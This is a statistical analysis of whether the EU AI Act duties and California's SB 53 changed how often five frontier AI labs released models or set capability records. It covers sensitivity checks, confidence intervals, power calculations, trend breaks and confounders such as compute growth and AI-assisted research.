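The five labs had 20% more launch days in the first year of the EU duties than in the year before. The count rose year over year from 10 to 13 for August to December, when only the EU duties applied, and from 20 to 23 for January to the start of August, when SB 53 also applied.

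The second total stays higher than the first under small changes to dates or counting. Counting Llama 4 twice raises the first total to 31. An older table from Epoch AI dates the last Gemini 2.5 Pro update to 17 June 2025, the same day as a Flash update, which would lower the first total to 29. The ratio of the second total to the first stays between 1.16 and 1.24. Leaving out open-weight models has a larger effect, mainly because all of Meta's launches in the first year were open-weight. The totals become 26 and 34, a ratio of 1.31.

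### The increase depends on Anthropic

Anthropic went from 3 launch days to 11, an increase of eight. The whole group increased by only six, so the other four labs together had fewer launch days after the EU duties began than before. Repeating the count five times, leaving out a different lab each time, shows how much the group's increase depends on Anthropic.

| Lab left out | Before | After | Rate ratio |
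|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 36 | 1.20 |
| OpenAI | 21 | 25 | 1.19 |
| Anthropic | 27 | 25 | 0.93 |
| Google | 19 | 28 | 1.47 |
| xAI | 26 | 32 | 1.23 |
| Meta | 27 | 34 | 1.26 |

Anthropic is the only lab whose removal turns the group's speed-up into a slowdown. Its ratio of second-year to first-year launches is 3.67, compared with 1.22 for OpenAI, exactly 1 for xAI, 0.73 for Google and 0.67 for Meta. Only OpenAI's ratio is close to the group's. Anthropic launched about once every four months in the first year and once every 33 days in the second, matching OpenAI's second-year pace.

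Removing Anthropic as an outlier and reporting 27 and 25 as the real result would be wrong, because the laws apply to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI and Google, and a lab that speeds up under a law is part of the evidence about that law. But "frontier labs released more models after the EU duties began" suggests a general change, while these counts show a very large change at one lab and small, mixed changes at the others.

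The fall among the other four labs also depends on how updates are counted. Between 31 March and 17 June 2025, Google released three versions each of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on six different days. It had no comparable run of updates in the second year. If updates under an existing name are excluded, the five labs go from 23 launch days to 35, and the four without Anthropic go from 20 to 24. This count is also flawed, because labs have become more likely to give an update a new version number. Still, a drop of two launch days that disappears under another reasonable rule is very weak evidence that the EU duties slowed any lab.

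### The same count for SB 53

Epoch's table covers the first 225 days of SB 53, from 1 January to 13 August 2026. The 225 days before the law took effect run from 21 May to 31 December 2025. Because the two periods cover different seasons, the table below also counts releases for the same calendar dates a year earlier.

| Lab | 21 May to 31 Dec 2025 | 1 Jan to 13 Aug 2025 | 1 Jan to 13 Aug 2026 |
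|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Google | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| xAI | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Meta | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 23 | 26 |

The SB 53 period had 37% more launch days than the 225 days immediately before it and 13% more than the same dates in 2025. The two figures differ largely because Google had many launch days in spring 2025, which falls mostly outside the first comparison period but entirely within the second.

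Without Anthropic, the other four labs' releases rise from 14 to 19 in the first comparison and fall from 20 to 19 in the second. Whether these labs appear to have sped up therefore depends on the baseline. The second comparison is better because it holds the season constant. It supports SB 53's critics slightly more than the headline count does, but a drop of one release is almost no change.

No lab had fewer launch days under SB 53 than in the 225 days before it. On the calendar-matched comparison, Google and OpenAI had fewer, but OpenAI's count fell by only one, and Google's drop again comes mostly from the Gemini 2.5 updates. These drops are weak evidence that the transparency report delayed every launch by weeks, even though these two labs released most often in 2025 and would be expected to show such a delay most.

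### Counting only the models that set records

Launch days treat a cheap small model and a new flagship alike. Capability records, counted here on the ECI, leave out the minor launches.

Five models set records in the year before the EU duties applied: o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro. Eight did in the year after, a ratio of 1.60: GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5. OpenAI set six of the eight and Anthropic set one. Without Anthropic, the count still rises from five to seven. Anthropic was behind the increase in launches but had little to do with the increase in records, which makes it harder to dismiss the whole speed-up as a quirk of one company.

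This count can leave out a strong model that narrowly misses the record. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 154.98 when the record was 155.07, and it came out on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 156.22. A measure that included near misses would credit both labs.

Around the SB 53 date, the result depends on where the count stops. With 225 days on each side, records fall from five to four, a ratio of 0.80. That count leaves out two later records in the ranking in Epoch AI's *Models*: a score of 164 for a model Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, and 166 for one OpenAI released on 3 September. Those dates match the launches of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

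| End of the later period | Days on each side | Records before | Records after | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 August 2026 | 225 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 1 September 2026 | 244 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 3 September 2026 | 246 | 5 | 6 | 1.20 |
| 17 September 2026 | 260 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |

Extending both periods by 21 days changes the result from a 20% fall to a 20% rise. The earlier period's count stays the same because no model set a record between 30 April and 20 May 2025. Extending both periods by another two weeks adds o3, released on 16 April 2025, to the earlier period and makes the counts equal again. The last row assumes that no lab set a further record between 4 and 17 September.

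GPT-6 Astra's release date should be slightly later than the one Epoch lists, under the rule for restricted releases. OpenAI gave the model first to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promised it to ordinary subscribers and developers "in the coming days", Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The six-to-five result still holds if general access began by 16 September.

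Two people using the same index and method could correctly report opposite findings about SB 53 if they published three weeks apart, because their counts would end on different dates. The simplest protection is to show the result for several end dates, as the table does.

Even when the same calendar dates are compared in both years, the result depends on the end date. From 1 January to 13 August, there were four records in both 2025 and 2026. Extending both years to 3 September leaves 2025 at four and raises 2026 to six. The European result depends less on the end date. Lengthening both of its periods by 33 days to include the September records changes the counts from five and eight to five and ten.

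### What Epoch's table leaves out

Epoch's table lists only models with an ECI score, so it leaves out some releases. In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that the index ranked 198 models. Epoch's broader model list has 390 entries.

The omissions are easiest to check for OpenAI. endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a list of model launch and retirement dates, includes several models missing from the Epoch table, including o1-pro, GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex. Counting only the text models on that list, OpenAI had 9 launch days in the year before the EU duties took effect and 15 in the year after, compared with Epoch's 9 and 11.

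That list also has gaps. It excludes models in preview and models available only through ChatGPT, and it has no separate entries for the two GPT-4o updates or for GPT-4.5, all of which fall in the first year. Merging the two lists, and counting GPT-5.1 and its Codex version as one launch, gives 13 launches in the first year and 15 in the second. If these counts replace Epoch's for OpenAI, the five-lab totals are 34 and 40, a ratio of 1.18. Without Anthropic, they are 31 and 29, a ratio of 0.94. Both ratios are almost the same as the original ones, which suggests that the missing OpenAI models don't bias the comparison much. Epoch's table may have different gaps for the other labs. For example, it omits Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

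The release dates mostly agree across sources. Anthropic's notes record nine model launches between October 2025 and July 2026, and Epoch lists the same nine on the same days. For OpenAI, the merged lists differ by 12 days on o1 and by one day on GPT-5.1, but neither difference moves a model across a legal date. They differ by two months on GPT-5 Pro, which the endoflife.date list puts on 7 August 2025 with the rest of the GPT-5 family. Using that date would remove one launch day from OpenAI's second year.

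The scores are less stable than the dates, because Epoch recalculates its index as new benchmark results arrive. This hardly matters for launch days, but it can create or erase a record. In Epoch's older data, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.63 and GPT-5.3 Codex scored 155.89, so Gemini set a record when it came out two weeks after Codex. In the September data, Gemini has 154.61 and Codex has 156.22, so Gemini's release no longer counts as a record. If it did, the 225-day count for SB 53 would be five before and five after.

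Claude Fable 5 could also have lost its record to a score revision. Its first published score was 161, one point above GPT-5.5 Pro. By September its score had risen to 162.48 and GPT-5.5 Pro's to 161.71, reducing the lead to 0.77 points. If a later revision put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, the SB 53 count to 13 August would drop to five and three.

Recent models may also be missing because benchmark results take time to collect. A model launched in early August could still have lacked a score when Epoch took the data on 1 September. Such gaps would make the latest months look slower than they were.

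### August to November 2026

Epoch's table ends 11 days after the Commission's enforcement powers began, so data on later releases comes from the labs' announcements and platform notes. The table below stops on 26 November and leaves out image, voice and video models and versions built for cybersecurity. Where the exact launch date is unclear, "by" marks the first date another source shows the model in use.

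| Lab | Launches from 2 August to 26 November 2026 | Launch days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22 Sep), GPT-6.1 Sol (29 Sep), GPT-6.1 Terra (26 Oct), GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17 Nov) | 5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 (1 Sep), Opus 5.5 (22 Sep), Sonnet 5.5 (28 Sep), Haiku 5.5 (7 Oct), Fable 5.2 (by 9 Nov) | 5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash (13 Aug), 3.8 Flash (by 13 Oct), Gemini 4 Argon (13 Oct), Carbon (10 Nov), Hydrogen (12 Nov), Neon (18 Nov) | 6 |
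| xAI | Grok 4.6 (12 Aug), Grok 4.7 (by 30 Sep) | 2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 (5 Aug), Muse Spark 1.3 (by September), Muse Wonder and Muse Ember (by 9 Nov) | At least 2 |

The OpenAI dates come from the endoflife.date list, and OpenAI's Norwegian release notes, *Versjonsmerknader*, confirm the date for GPT-6.1 Terra. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record when each model reached Google's platform. They are the source for Google's dates and for the "by" dates for Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and the two newest Muse models. Muse Spark 1.3 appears in a September ranking by Artificial Analysis. Meta's total is a minimum because Wonder and Ember may have launched on the same day as Muse Spark 1.3.

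This count also excludes restricted models. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, it released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.2 counts because individual subscribers and developers can use it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A lab's own release notes can omit a flagship model. Anthropic's run to 12 November but don't include Fable 5.2, although Google's customers had it by 9 November.

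These labs had at least 20 launch days in the 117 days after enforcement began. Epoch's table lists 14 for the same labs in the 117 days before enforcement, and 11 for the same dates in 2025. Releases clearly did not halt when fines became possible.

It is harder to say how much faster the labs became, because the new list includes even models without an index score. The comparison is fairest for the two labs with good dated lists in both years. Between August and late November, Anthropic had four launch days in the first year and five in the second. OpenAI had six and then five, based on the merged list. Nearly all of the apparent jump therefore comes from Google, xAI and Meta, whose 2025 figures come only from Epoch's table and may be too low.

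Staggered launches also inflate the autumn count. Google released the four Gemini 4 models on four different days, three of them within nine days in November, and Anthropic spread the Claude 5.5 family over 15 days. Counting each family once cuts the 2026 total from 20 to 13 and the 2025 total from 11 to 8. Some of these models were also short-lived. From 15 December, nine weeks after Gemini 4 Argon's launch, Google will send all requests for it to Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. A customer might reasonably regard the two as one model and an update, but the counting rule treats them as two releases because they launched on different days.

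## Testing for chance and for a slowdown too small to see

The five labs had 30 launch days in the year before the EU duties applied and 36 in the year after. Counts like these vary from year to year even when nothing important has changed, because a launch planned for late July can slip into August. It therefore helps to know how large a difference chance alone could produce.

### An interval for the rate ratio

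Call the earlier count a and the later count b. If both periods are equally long, the rate ratio is r = b/a, here 36/30 = 1.2. An approximate 95% interval for it is

exp(ln r ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

The formula uses logarithms so that a halving and a doubling count as equally large changes. The ratios 0.5 and 2 are different distances from 1, but their logarithms are the same distance from 0. The square root is the standard error of ln r, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its mean. Small counts have large reciprocals, so they give wide intervals.

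For counts of 30 and 36, ln r is 0.182 and the standard error is 0.247. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives 0.485, so the interval runs from −0.302 to 0.667 on the log scale, or from 0.74 to 1.95 as a ratio. The underlying pace of launches could have fallen by 26%, stayed the same or nearly doubled. If the pace had been identical in both years, 66 launches would split at least as unevenly as 36 to 30 more than half the time.

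The same formula gives these intervals for the other comparisons:

| Comparison | Before | After | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU date, five labs | 30 | 36 | 1.20 | 0.74 to 1.95 |
| EU date, without Anthropic | 27 | 25 | 0.93 | 0.54 to 1.60 |
| EU date, Anthropic only | 3 | 11 | 3.67 | 1.02 to 13.1 |
| EU date, capability records | 5 | 8 | 1.60 | 0.52 to 4.89 |
| SB 53, 225 days on each side | 19 | 26 | 1.37 | 0.76 to 2.47 |
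| SB 53, same dates in 2025 and 2026 | 23 | 26 | 1.13 | 0.65 to 1.98 |
| SB 53, records to 13 August 2026 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.21 to 2.98 |

Only Anthropic's interval excludes 1, and it does so narrowly. The approximation behind the interval is poor when a count is as low as 3. An exact calculation gives about a 6% chance that 14 launches would split 11 to 3 or more unevenly if the pace had not changed. Anthropic also had the largest rise of the five labs, and chance is more likely to produce an extreme result somewhere among five labs than in one lab considered alone.

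### Launches that are not independent

The formula assumes that launches are independent random events, but labs plan them. A lab that released a model exactly every 60 days would have six or seven launches every year, so a fall to four would clearly indicate a change, even though the formula would class it as consistent with chance. OpenAI and Anthropic launched models somewhat regularly in the year after the EU date. The standard deviation of the gaps between their launches was a little over 60% of the average gap, compared with about 100% for independent launches. This kind of regularity makes the true interval narrower than the one the formula gives.

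Clustered launches make the interval wider. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched models on 5 February 2026, and xAI, OpenAI and Meta launched within two days of each other in July. If labs time launches to answer their rivals, some of these launches are not independent evidence. In the extreme case where every launch was one of a pair, the 30 and 36 launches would count as 15 and 18 independent events, and the interval would widen to 0.60 to 2.38.

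The monthly totals for the five labs roughly indicate which tendency is stronger. Within each year, the variance of these totals was about three-quarters of their average. If launches were independent, the variance would be expected to equal the average, but with only 24 months of data, a variance this low would still occur about one time in five. Treating the lower variance as real narrows the main interval to between 0.79 and 1.82, which still includes a considerable slowdown.

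This dependence is easier to estimate with more groups. Czuma (2026), in *the em—dash em—beds in Congress*, counted em dashes in 146,239 press releases from 480 congressional offices and adjusted the uncertainty for the house style that releases from the same office share. That adjustment is reliable only with many groups, and five labs are too few.

### How many launches it would take

Suppose compliance adds 7 days to a 50-day release cycle. Fifty days is realistic, since the five labs averaged one launch day per lab every 51 days in the year after the EU date. The cycle becomes 57 days, so the rate ratio is 50/57 = 0.877 and the pace falls by 12%.

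Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. To reach that here, the counts must be large enough that

|ln r| = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/a + 1/b)

The 1.96 sets the usual threshold for significance. The 0.84 adds a margin so that chance pushes the result below the threshold only 20% of the time. Setting r to 0.877 and b to 0.877a gives a = 978 and b = 858, or roughly 900 launches on each side. At 30 launch days a year, an analyst would need 33 years of data before the law and 33 after it.

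| Days added to a 50-day cycle | Fall in pace | Launches needed before the law | Years on each side, at 30 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 4,762 | 159 |
| 7 | 12% | 978 | 33 |
| 14 | 22% | 294 | 10 |
| 30 | 38% | 92 | 3 |
| 50 | 50% | 49 | 1.6 |

Regular schedules would slightly reduce the number of launches needed. If the variance is three-quarters of what the formula assumes, the 7-day case needs about 730 launches, or 24 years. No plausible adjustment would cut that to one year.

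With one year of data on each side, launches would have to fall from 30 to about 12 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. For a 12% fall, the chance is about 8%, barely above the test's 5% false-alarm rate. A finding of "no statistically significant slowdown" is therefore almost no evidence against a fall that small. An analyst would get that result about 92% of the time even if a law had added a week to every lab's release cycle.

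### Which delays change the count

More data would not help at all with a delay that leaves work on the next model unaffected, because it lengthens only the first gap after the law. Suppose that a lab would otherwise release its nth model on day nG, where G is the normal gap, and that the law delays each model by d days. The gap between model n and the next one is then

[(n + 1)G + d] − [nG + d] = G

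The delay cancels out.

If the lab must finish each release before starting the next, the nth model after the law comes out on day n(G + d). Every gap is then G + d days, and the nth model is nd days late.

With a 50-day gap between launches and a 7-day delay, the two cases produce very different launch counts. In the first, each lab loses 7/50 of a launch in the first year and nothing afterwards. The five labs together lose only 0.7 of a launch, although every model still arrives a week late for as long as the law lasts. In the second, each lab drops from 7.3 launches a year to 6.4, so the five labs together lose about 4.5 launches every year. By the end of the first year, a lab's newest model is about six weeks late.

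Most labs probably fall somewhere in between. If a share s of the delay also holds up the next model, the gap becomes G + sd. When s is one half, a 7-day delay lengthens the gap from 50 to 53.5 days, and the pace falls by 6.5%. Detecting that drop would take about 3,500 launches in each period.

If a count misses a week of delay, customers still wait that extra week for each model, and a useful safety fix may also arrive a week late.

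### The earlier trend as the counterfactual

The five labs were already launching models more often before the EU duties took effect. By the same counting rule, Epoch AI's table gives them 17 launch days in the year to 1 August 2024, so the three yearly totals are 17, 30 and 36. The comparison so far has assumed that the labs would have had another 30 launch days without the duties, but the counterfactual should continue the earlier rise.

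The labs had 36 launch days, 20% more than the previous year but fewer than if the earlier trend had continued. Adding another 13 launch days would have brought them to 43, and growing by the same 76% again would have brought them to 53. The actual count is 16% below the first figure and 32% below the second, so a critic of the EU duties could use the same data to argue that there was a large slowdown.

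The critic's calculation is even less certain than the simple one, because it also depends on an estimate of the earlier growth. For the version with constant percentage growth, the ratio of actual to expected launches is 36 × 17/30² = 0.68. The square root in the formula becomes √(1/36 + 4/30 + 1/17), with a 4 because the middle year counts twice, and the 95% interval runs from 0.27 to 1.70. The first total is also probably too low, because Epoch's table contains no xAI model before December 2024. Without xAI, the totals are 17, 26 and 32, and the projections fall to 35 and 40. The constant-percentage version also assumes growth of 76% a year, which could not have lasted long.

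Interrupted time-series analysis is the standard way to make this comparison. The analyst fits a trend to the data before a date, allows it to change at that date, and estimates the change. In its simplest form,

y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D + β₃D(t − T)

Here y is the outcome, t is time, T is the date of the law, and D is 0 before T and 1 from then on. β₁ is the trend before T, β₂ is the step at T, and β₃ is the change in slope after T. In a series of capability scores, a one-off delay to every model would appear as a step down, because each score would arrive later, while delays that accumulate would reduce the slope.

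A simple before-and-after ratio can be correct and still suggest the wrong timing. Czuma tested whether em dashes without spaces became more common in congressional press releases after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The before-and-after comparison gave a ratio of 1.55, but the time-series model found no upward step at that date. Use began to climb later, and almost the whole increase came in 2025.

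Czuma also tried three false dates from before ChatGPT's release and found ratios between 0.94 and 1.06, close to 1, as they should be. The release counts fail the equivalent test. Moving the dividing date back to 2 August 2024, a year before the EU duties applied, gives a ratio of 1.76, a larger change than at the real date. The pace of launches was therefore already changing before the duties applied.

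Even a clear break in the trend at the right moment would not show what caused it. Czuma had far more data than there are model releases, but could not separate the spread of AI writing tools from staff turnover after the 2024 election. Likewise, the effect of the EU duties would be mixed with that of anything else that changed in August 2025, and the trend might have steepened without any law.

### A line through five records

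Capability scores give more information per release than a count, because each record has a size as well as a date. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses an arbitrary but linear scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In theory, a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, so comparing slopes makes sense.

The five records from the year before the EU duties applied have these dates and scores in the September 2026 data:

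| Model | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.64 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.63 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.06 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.51 |

The best-fitting straight line through them rises by 14.4 points a year. Extended to 9 June 2026, it predicts a record of 162.6. Claude Fable 5, released that day, scored 162.5.

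It is tempting to conclude that the laws cost nothing, since capabilities arrived exactly on schedule. But the prediction is very uncertain. The 95% interval for a new point is

± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx)

n is the number of records, s is their typical distance from the line (1.26 points), and t is a multiplier of 3.18, larger than the usual 1.96 because five records give little information about the scatter. The last term compares how far ahead the forecast is with how widely the records are spread in time. Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the five dates from their average, x̄. The records span 271 days, but the forecast date is 478 days past their average date, so this term is 4.9.

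The resulting interval is 9.9 points either way, from 152.7 to 172.5. At 14.4 points a year, 9.9 points is about eight months of progress. The near-perfect match is mostly luck, because Fable 5 could have arrived about eight months behind the earlier trend and still been consistent with it.

The choice of end date is part of that luck. Seven of the eight records set after the EU date fall below the extended line. The average across all eight is 0.7 points below it, or about 19 days of progress. GPT-5 Pro was 2.6 points below the line in October 2025, and an analyst who stopped there could have reported that the frontier was more than two months behind.

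The result also depends on revisions to the scores. Refitting the line to the scores and dates in an older table from Epoch AI gives a slope of 15.4 points a year and a predicted score of 163.7 for Fable 5. ProPakistani reported that the model's first published score was 161, 2.7 points below that prediction. Scores from different versions of the index are not strictly comparable, but anyone who wrote down a forecast in advance would have faced this problem.

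A fairer test uses all 13 records and allows both a step and a change in slope on 2 August 2025. The slope rises from 14.4 to 16.7 points a year, a change of 2.2 before rounding, with a 95% interval from −3.0 to +7.5. The estimated step is −1.7 points, with an interval from −4.5 to +1.0. Taken literally, these estimates describe a one-off delay of about six weeks followed by faster progress, which is roughly what a delay without knock-on effects would look like. But both intervals include zero, and the step depends heavily on GPT-5 Pro's weak record. The intervals are probably also too narrow, because the calculation treats the scores as independent even though each record has to beat the one before.

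SB 53 is even harder to test this way. Only four records fall between the two laws and only four after the second, so a separate slope for each period would be close to meaningless.

### Epoch's own trend

Epoch AI fits a single straight line to the same 13 records and finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The line spans both legal dates. The earlier rate was 6 points a year, for models without reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem before answering.

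Later records have stayed close to the line. The line predicts 165.3 for 3 September 2026, a month after the Commission's enforcement powers began, with a 90% prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) lists two newer models at the top of the index in November. The line predicts 168.3 for 19 November.

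The scores are still changing by amounts that matter. Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that by late October it was level with Gemini 4 Argon, both at 166. Two points is about seven weeks of progress at the trend rate, longer than most delays the laws might plausibly cause.

Epoch's line is good evidence that progress did not collapse, but it cannot show how fast progress would have been without the duties. The line is fitted to 13 records, eight of them from after the EU date, so any slowdown the duties caused would have made it flatter.

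Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also tested formally for changes in the trend by comparing eight possible curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well the curve predicted later results, mainly by its error over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. On three of four measures of capability, two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit best. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, and Epoch warned that this left little power to detect a break.

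More frequent releases can make progress look faster because each small gain shows up sooner. To account for this, Epoch repeated that study's analysis with scores interpolated between records, and the main conclusions held.

The method is less useful for finding a slowdown caused by regulation. Epoch was looking for acceleration, and it constrained five of the eight curves so they could not bend downwards. It also did not test either date on which a law took effect. An analyst testing for a slowdown would have to let the curves bend downwards and choose the date beforehand.

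Even a large change is hard to date. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, which used data to December 2025, allowed one break in the ECI trend and placed it on 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from about 8 to 15 points a year. The 90% interval for that date spans 17 months, from March 2023 to August 2024. If a near-doubling of the pace cannot be dated more precisely than that, a 12% slowdown cannot be assigned to one of two laws that took effect five months apart.

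### Forecasts made before the duties applied

A forecast published before a law applies has an advantage as a counterfactual because nobody could have adjusted it to fit the outcome. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) came out on 30 May 2025, two months before the EU duties applied and four months before Newsom signed SB 53. It projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. SB 53 uses the same 10^26 FLOP threshold, so the forecast looks well suited to the question.

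The central case of Epoch AI's forecast extends past trends, with the compute of the largest training run growing 4.6-fold a year, the number of notable models growing 18% a year, and the number near the frontier growing 11% a year. Epoch AI states that it did not account for regulation affecting the number of models, so the forecast is a reasonable picture of a world without new rules. However, the EU had already adopted the AI Act, and labs could have been preparing for it.

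The forecast's range is too wide to help much in detecting a small slowdown. The conservative scenario has about 10 models by the start of 2027, and the aggressive one has about 80. When Epoch tested the method on past data, two-year forecasts missed by an average of 5 models across the four highest compute thresholds. The central forecast adds about 20 models during 2026. A 12% slowdown would remove two or three of them, about half the typical error.

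The forecast also differs from the launch-day counts because it includes a model only if it comes from a new training run. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which share a base model, therefore count once, and many of the updates in the launch-day counts would not appear. Since labs rarely disclose training compute, even the final total for 2026 will be an estimate.

Like Epoch's forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), published a month earlier, projected that the number of models above any fixed compute threshold would rise at an accelerating rate. But it also projected that the number of models trained with compute within a factor of ten of the largest model at the time would stay roughly constant at about 15 a year, with wide uncertainty. Someone who counts only these models could therefore reasonably use the previous year's level as the counterfactual.

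## Causes of faster releases unrelated to the laws

Whether the previous year's level or its growth is the better counterfactual depends on why labs were releasing more models and whether those causes persisted after the laws took effect. Such causes are confounders, factors other than the laws that changed how often labs released models over the same period and can hide the laws' effect or be mistaken for it.

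If other causes would have raised the five labs' launch days by 50%, from 30 to 45, and the EU duties then cut that total by 20%, the result would be 36, the number the labs had in the first year of the duties. An analyst would see a 20% rise, from 30 to 36, and miss the nine launch days lost to the duties.

In general, if other causes multiply launches by g and a law removes a share d, the rate ratio is r = g(1 − d), so d = 1 − r/g. The same 36 launch days fit very different amounts of drag:

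| Growth from other causes | Launch days expected without the duties | Drag implied by the actual 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | None; the duties would have added 20% |
| 20% | 36 | None |
| 30% | 39 | 8% |
| 50% | 45 | 20% |
| 76%, as in the previous year | 53 | 32% |
| 100% | 60 | 40% |

Estimating g therefore requires evidence about the causes. Cadence can be thought of as the pace of progress divided by the size of the step between releases. More compute and better research tools raise the pace, launching smaller updates shrinks the step, and competition can do both.

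### More compute, after a long lag

Labs use computing power to train models, to run experiments on how to train them, and to serve customers. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, writes that computing power is tripling every year. At that rate, the labs would have had about three times as much in the first year of the EU duties as in the year before. Their computing power would have roughly doubled between the midpoints of the 225-day periods before and after SB 53 took effect.

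Labs use much of any added compute to make each model larger, so tripling compute doesn't triple releases. Epoch AI assumed in a 2025 forecast that the largest training run would grow 4.6-fold a year. If a lab's total compute tripled while each flagship run needed 4.6 times as much, the lab could do about a third fewer such runs. Extra compute probably makes releases more frequent mostly through work that needs less compute than a flagship run, such as running more experiments at once or training an existing model further.

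New capacity also takes a long time to reach customers. Nvidia has announced its Rubin Ultra system for 2027, but Nesov, a forum commentator on AI hardware, expects companies to complete only a fraction of the buildout in 2028 and most of it in 2029. He considers such a delay normal. The largest training runs then take three to four months by outside estimates (gw, 2026, *gw's Shortform*), and further training and testing follow. A lab that launched a model in January 2026 had therefore probably committed to the chips well before Newsom signed SB 53.

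The timing of new hardware also differs between labs. Nesov argues that Google's Ironwood chips let Google and Anthropic serve larger flagship models in 2026 and 2027 than OpenAI can until its next Nvidia systems arrive. This advantage could help explain Anthropic's rise from 3 launch days to 11. But Google had the same chips, and its launch days fell from 11 to 8, so the hardware can't be the whole explanation.

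### AI systems that help build their successors

Labs increasingly use their own models to write code and run experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges, and that its engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic adds that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. In a more direct test, each new model tries to make training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that the speed-up rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026.

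Kwa estimates research speed from the code figures. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI doesn't help with anything else, eight times the code makes them about √8 = 2.8 times as productive. Research also needs compute for experiments, so Kwa models research speed as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute held fixed, 2.8 times the labour makes research about 1.8 times as fast. The table applies the same steps to the two earlier quarters and adds Anthropic's launch days from Epoch's table.

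| Quarter | Code per person, relative to 2021–2024 | Implied research speed | Anthropic launch days |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 2 |
| January to March 2026 | 5.8 | 1.6 | 2 |
| April to June 2026 | 8 | 1.8 | 4 |

The estimates may be too high because, as Kwa notes, AI often writes longer code for the same function. An earlier METR experiment gave a rough central estimate of 1.83 times as many lines. If that ratio applies here, the estimate of research speed for the last quarter falls to about 1.5.

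Code per person more than doubled around the day SB 53 took effect, so AI assistance could easily hide a slowdown caused by the law. But Anthropic's launch days first doubled before the steepest rise in code. It had one launch day in each of the three quarters from October 2024 to June 2025, then two in each of the next three. Only the second doubling, in spring 2026, coincided with the steepest rise. These counts are tiny, but they suggest that AI assistance doesn't explain all of Anthropic's increase.

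The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

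Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic had been more cautious in its August risk report, where it said that AI made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026).

Staff surveys are a poor way to determine how much AI speeds up developers' work. In March 2026, Anthropic's employees reported a median fourfold increase in their output. But in May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the survey cited there provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. Kwa recalls an earlier METR experiment in which software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

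A count of public releases may also have missed some of the acceleration, because faster research doesn't show up in the count until the lab launches the resulting models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace, but that its unreleased models don't fit that pattern.

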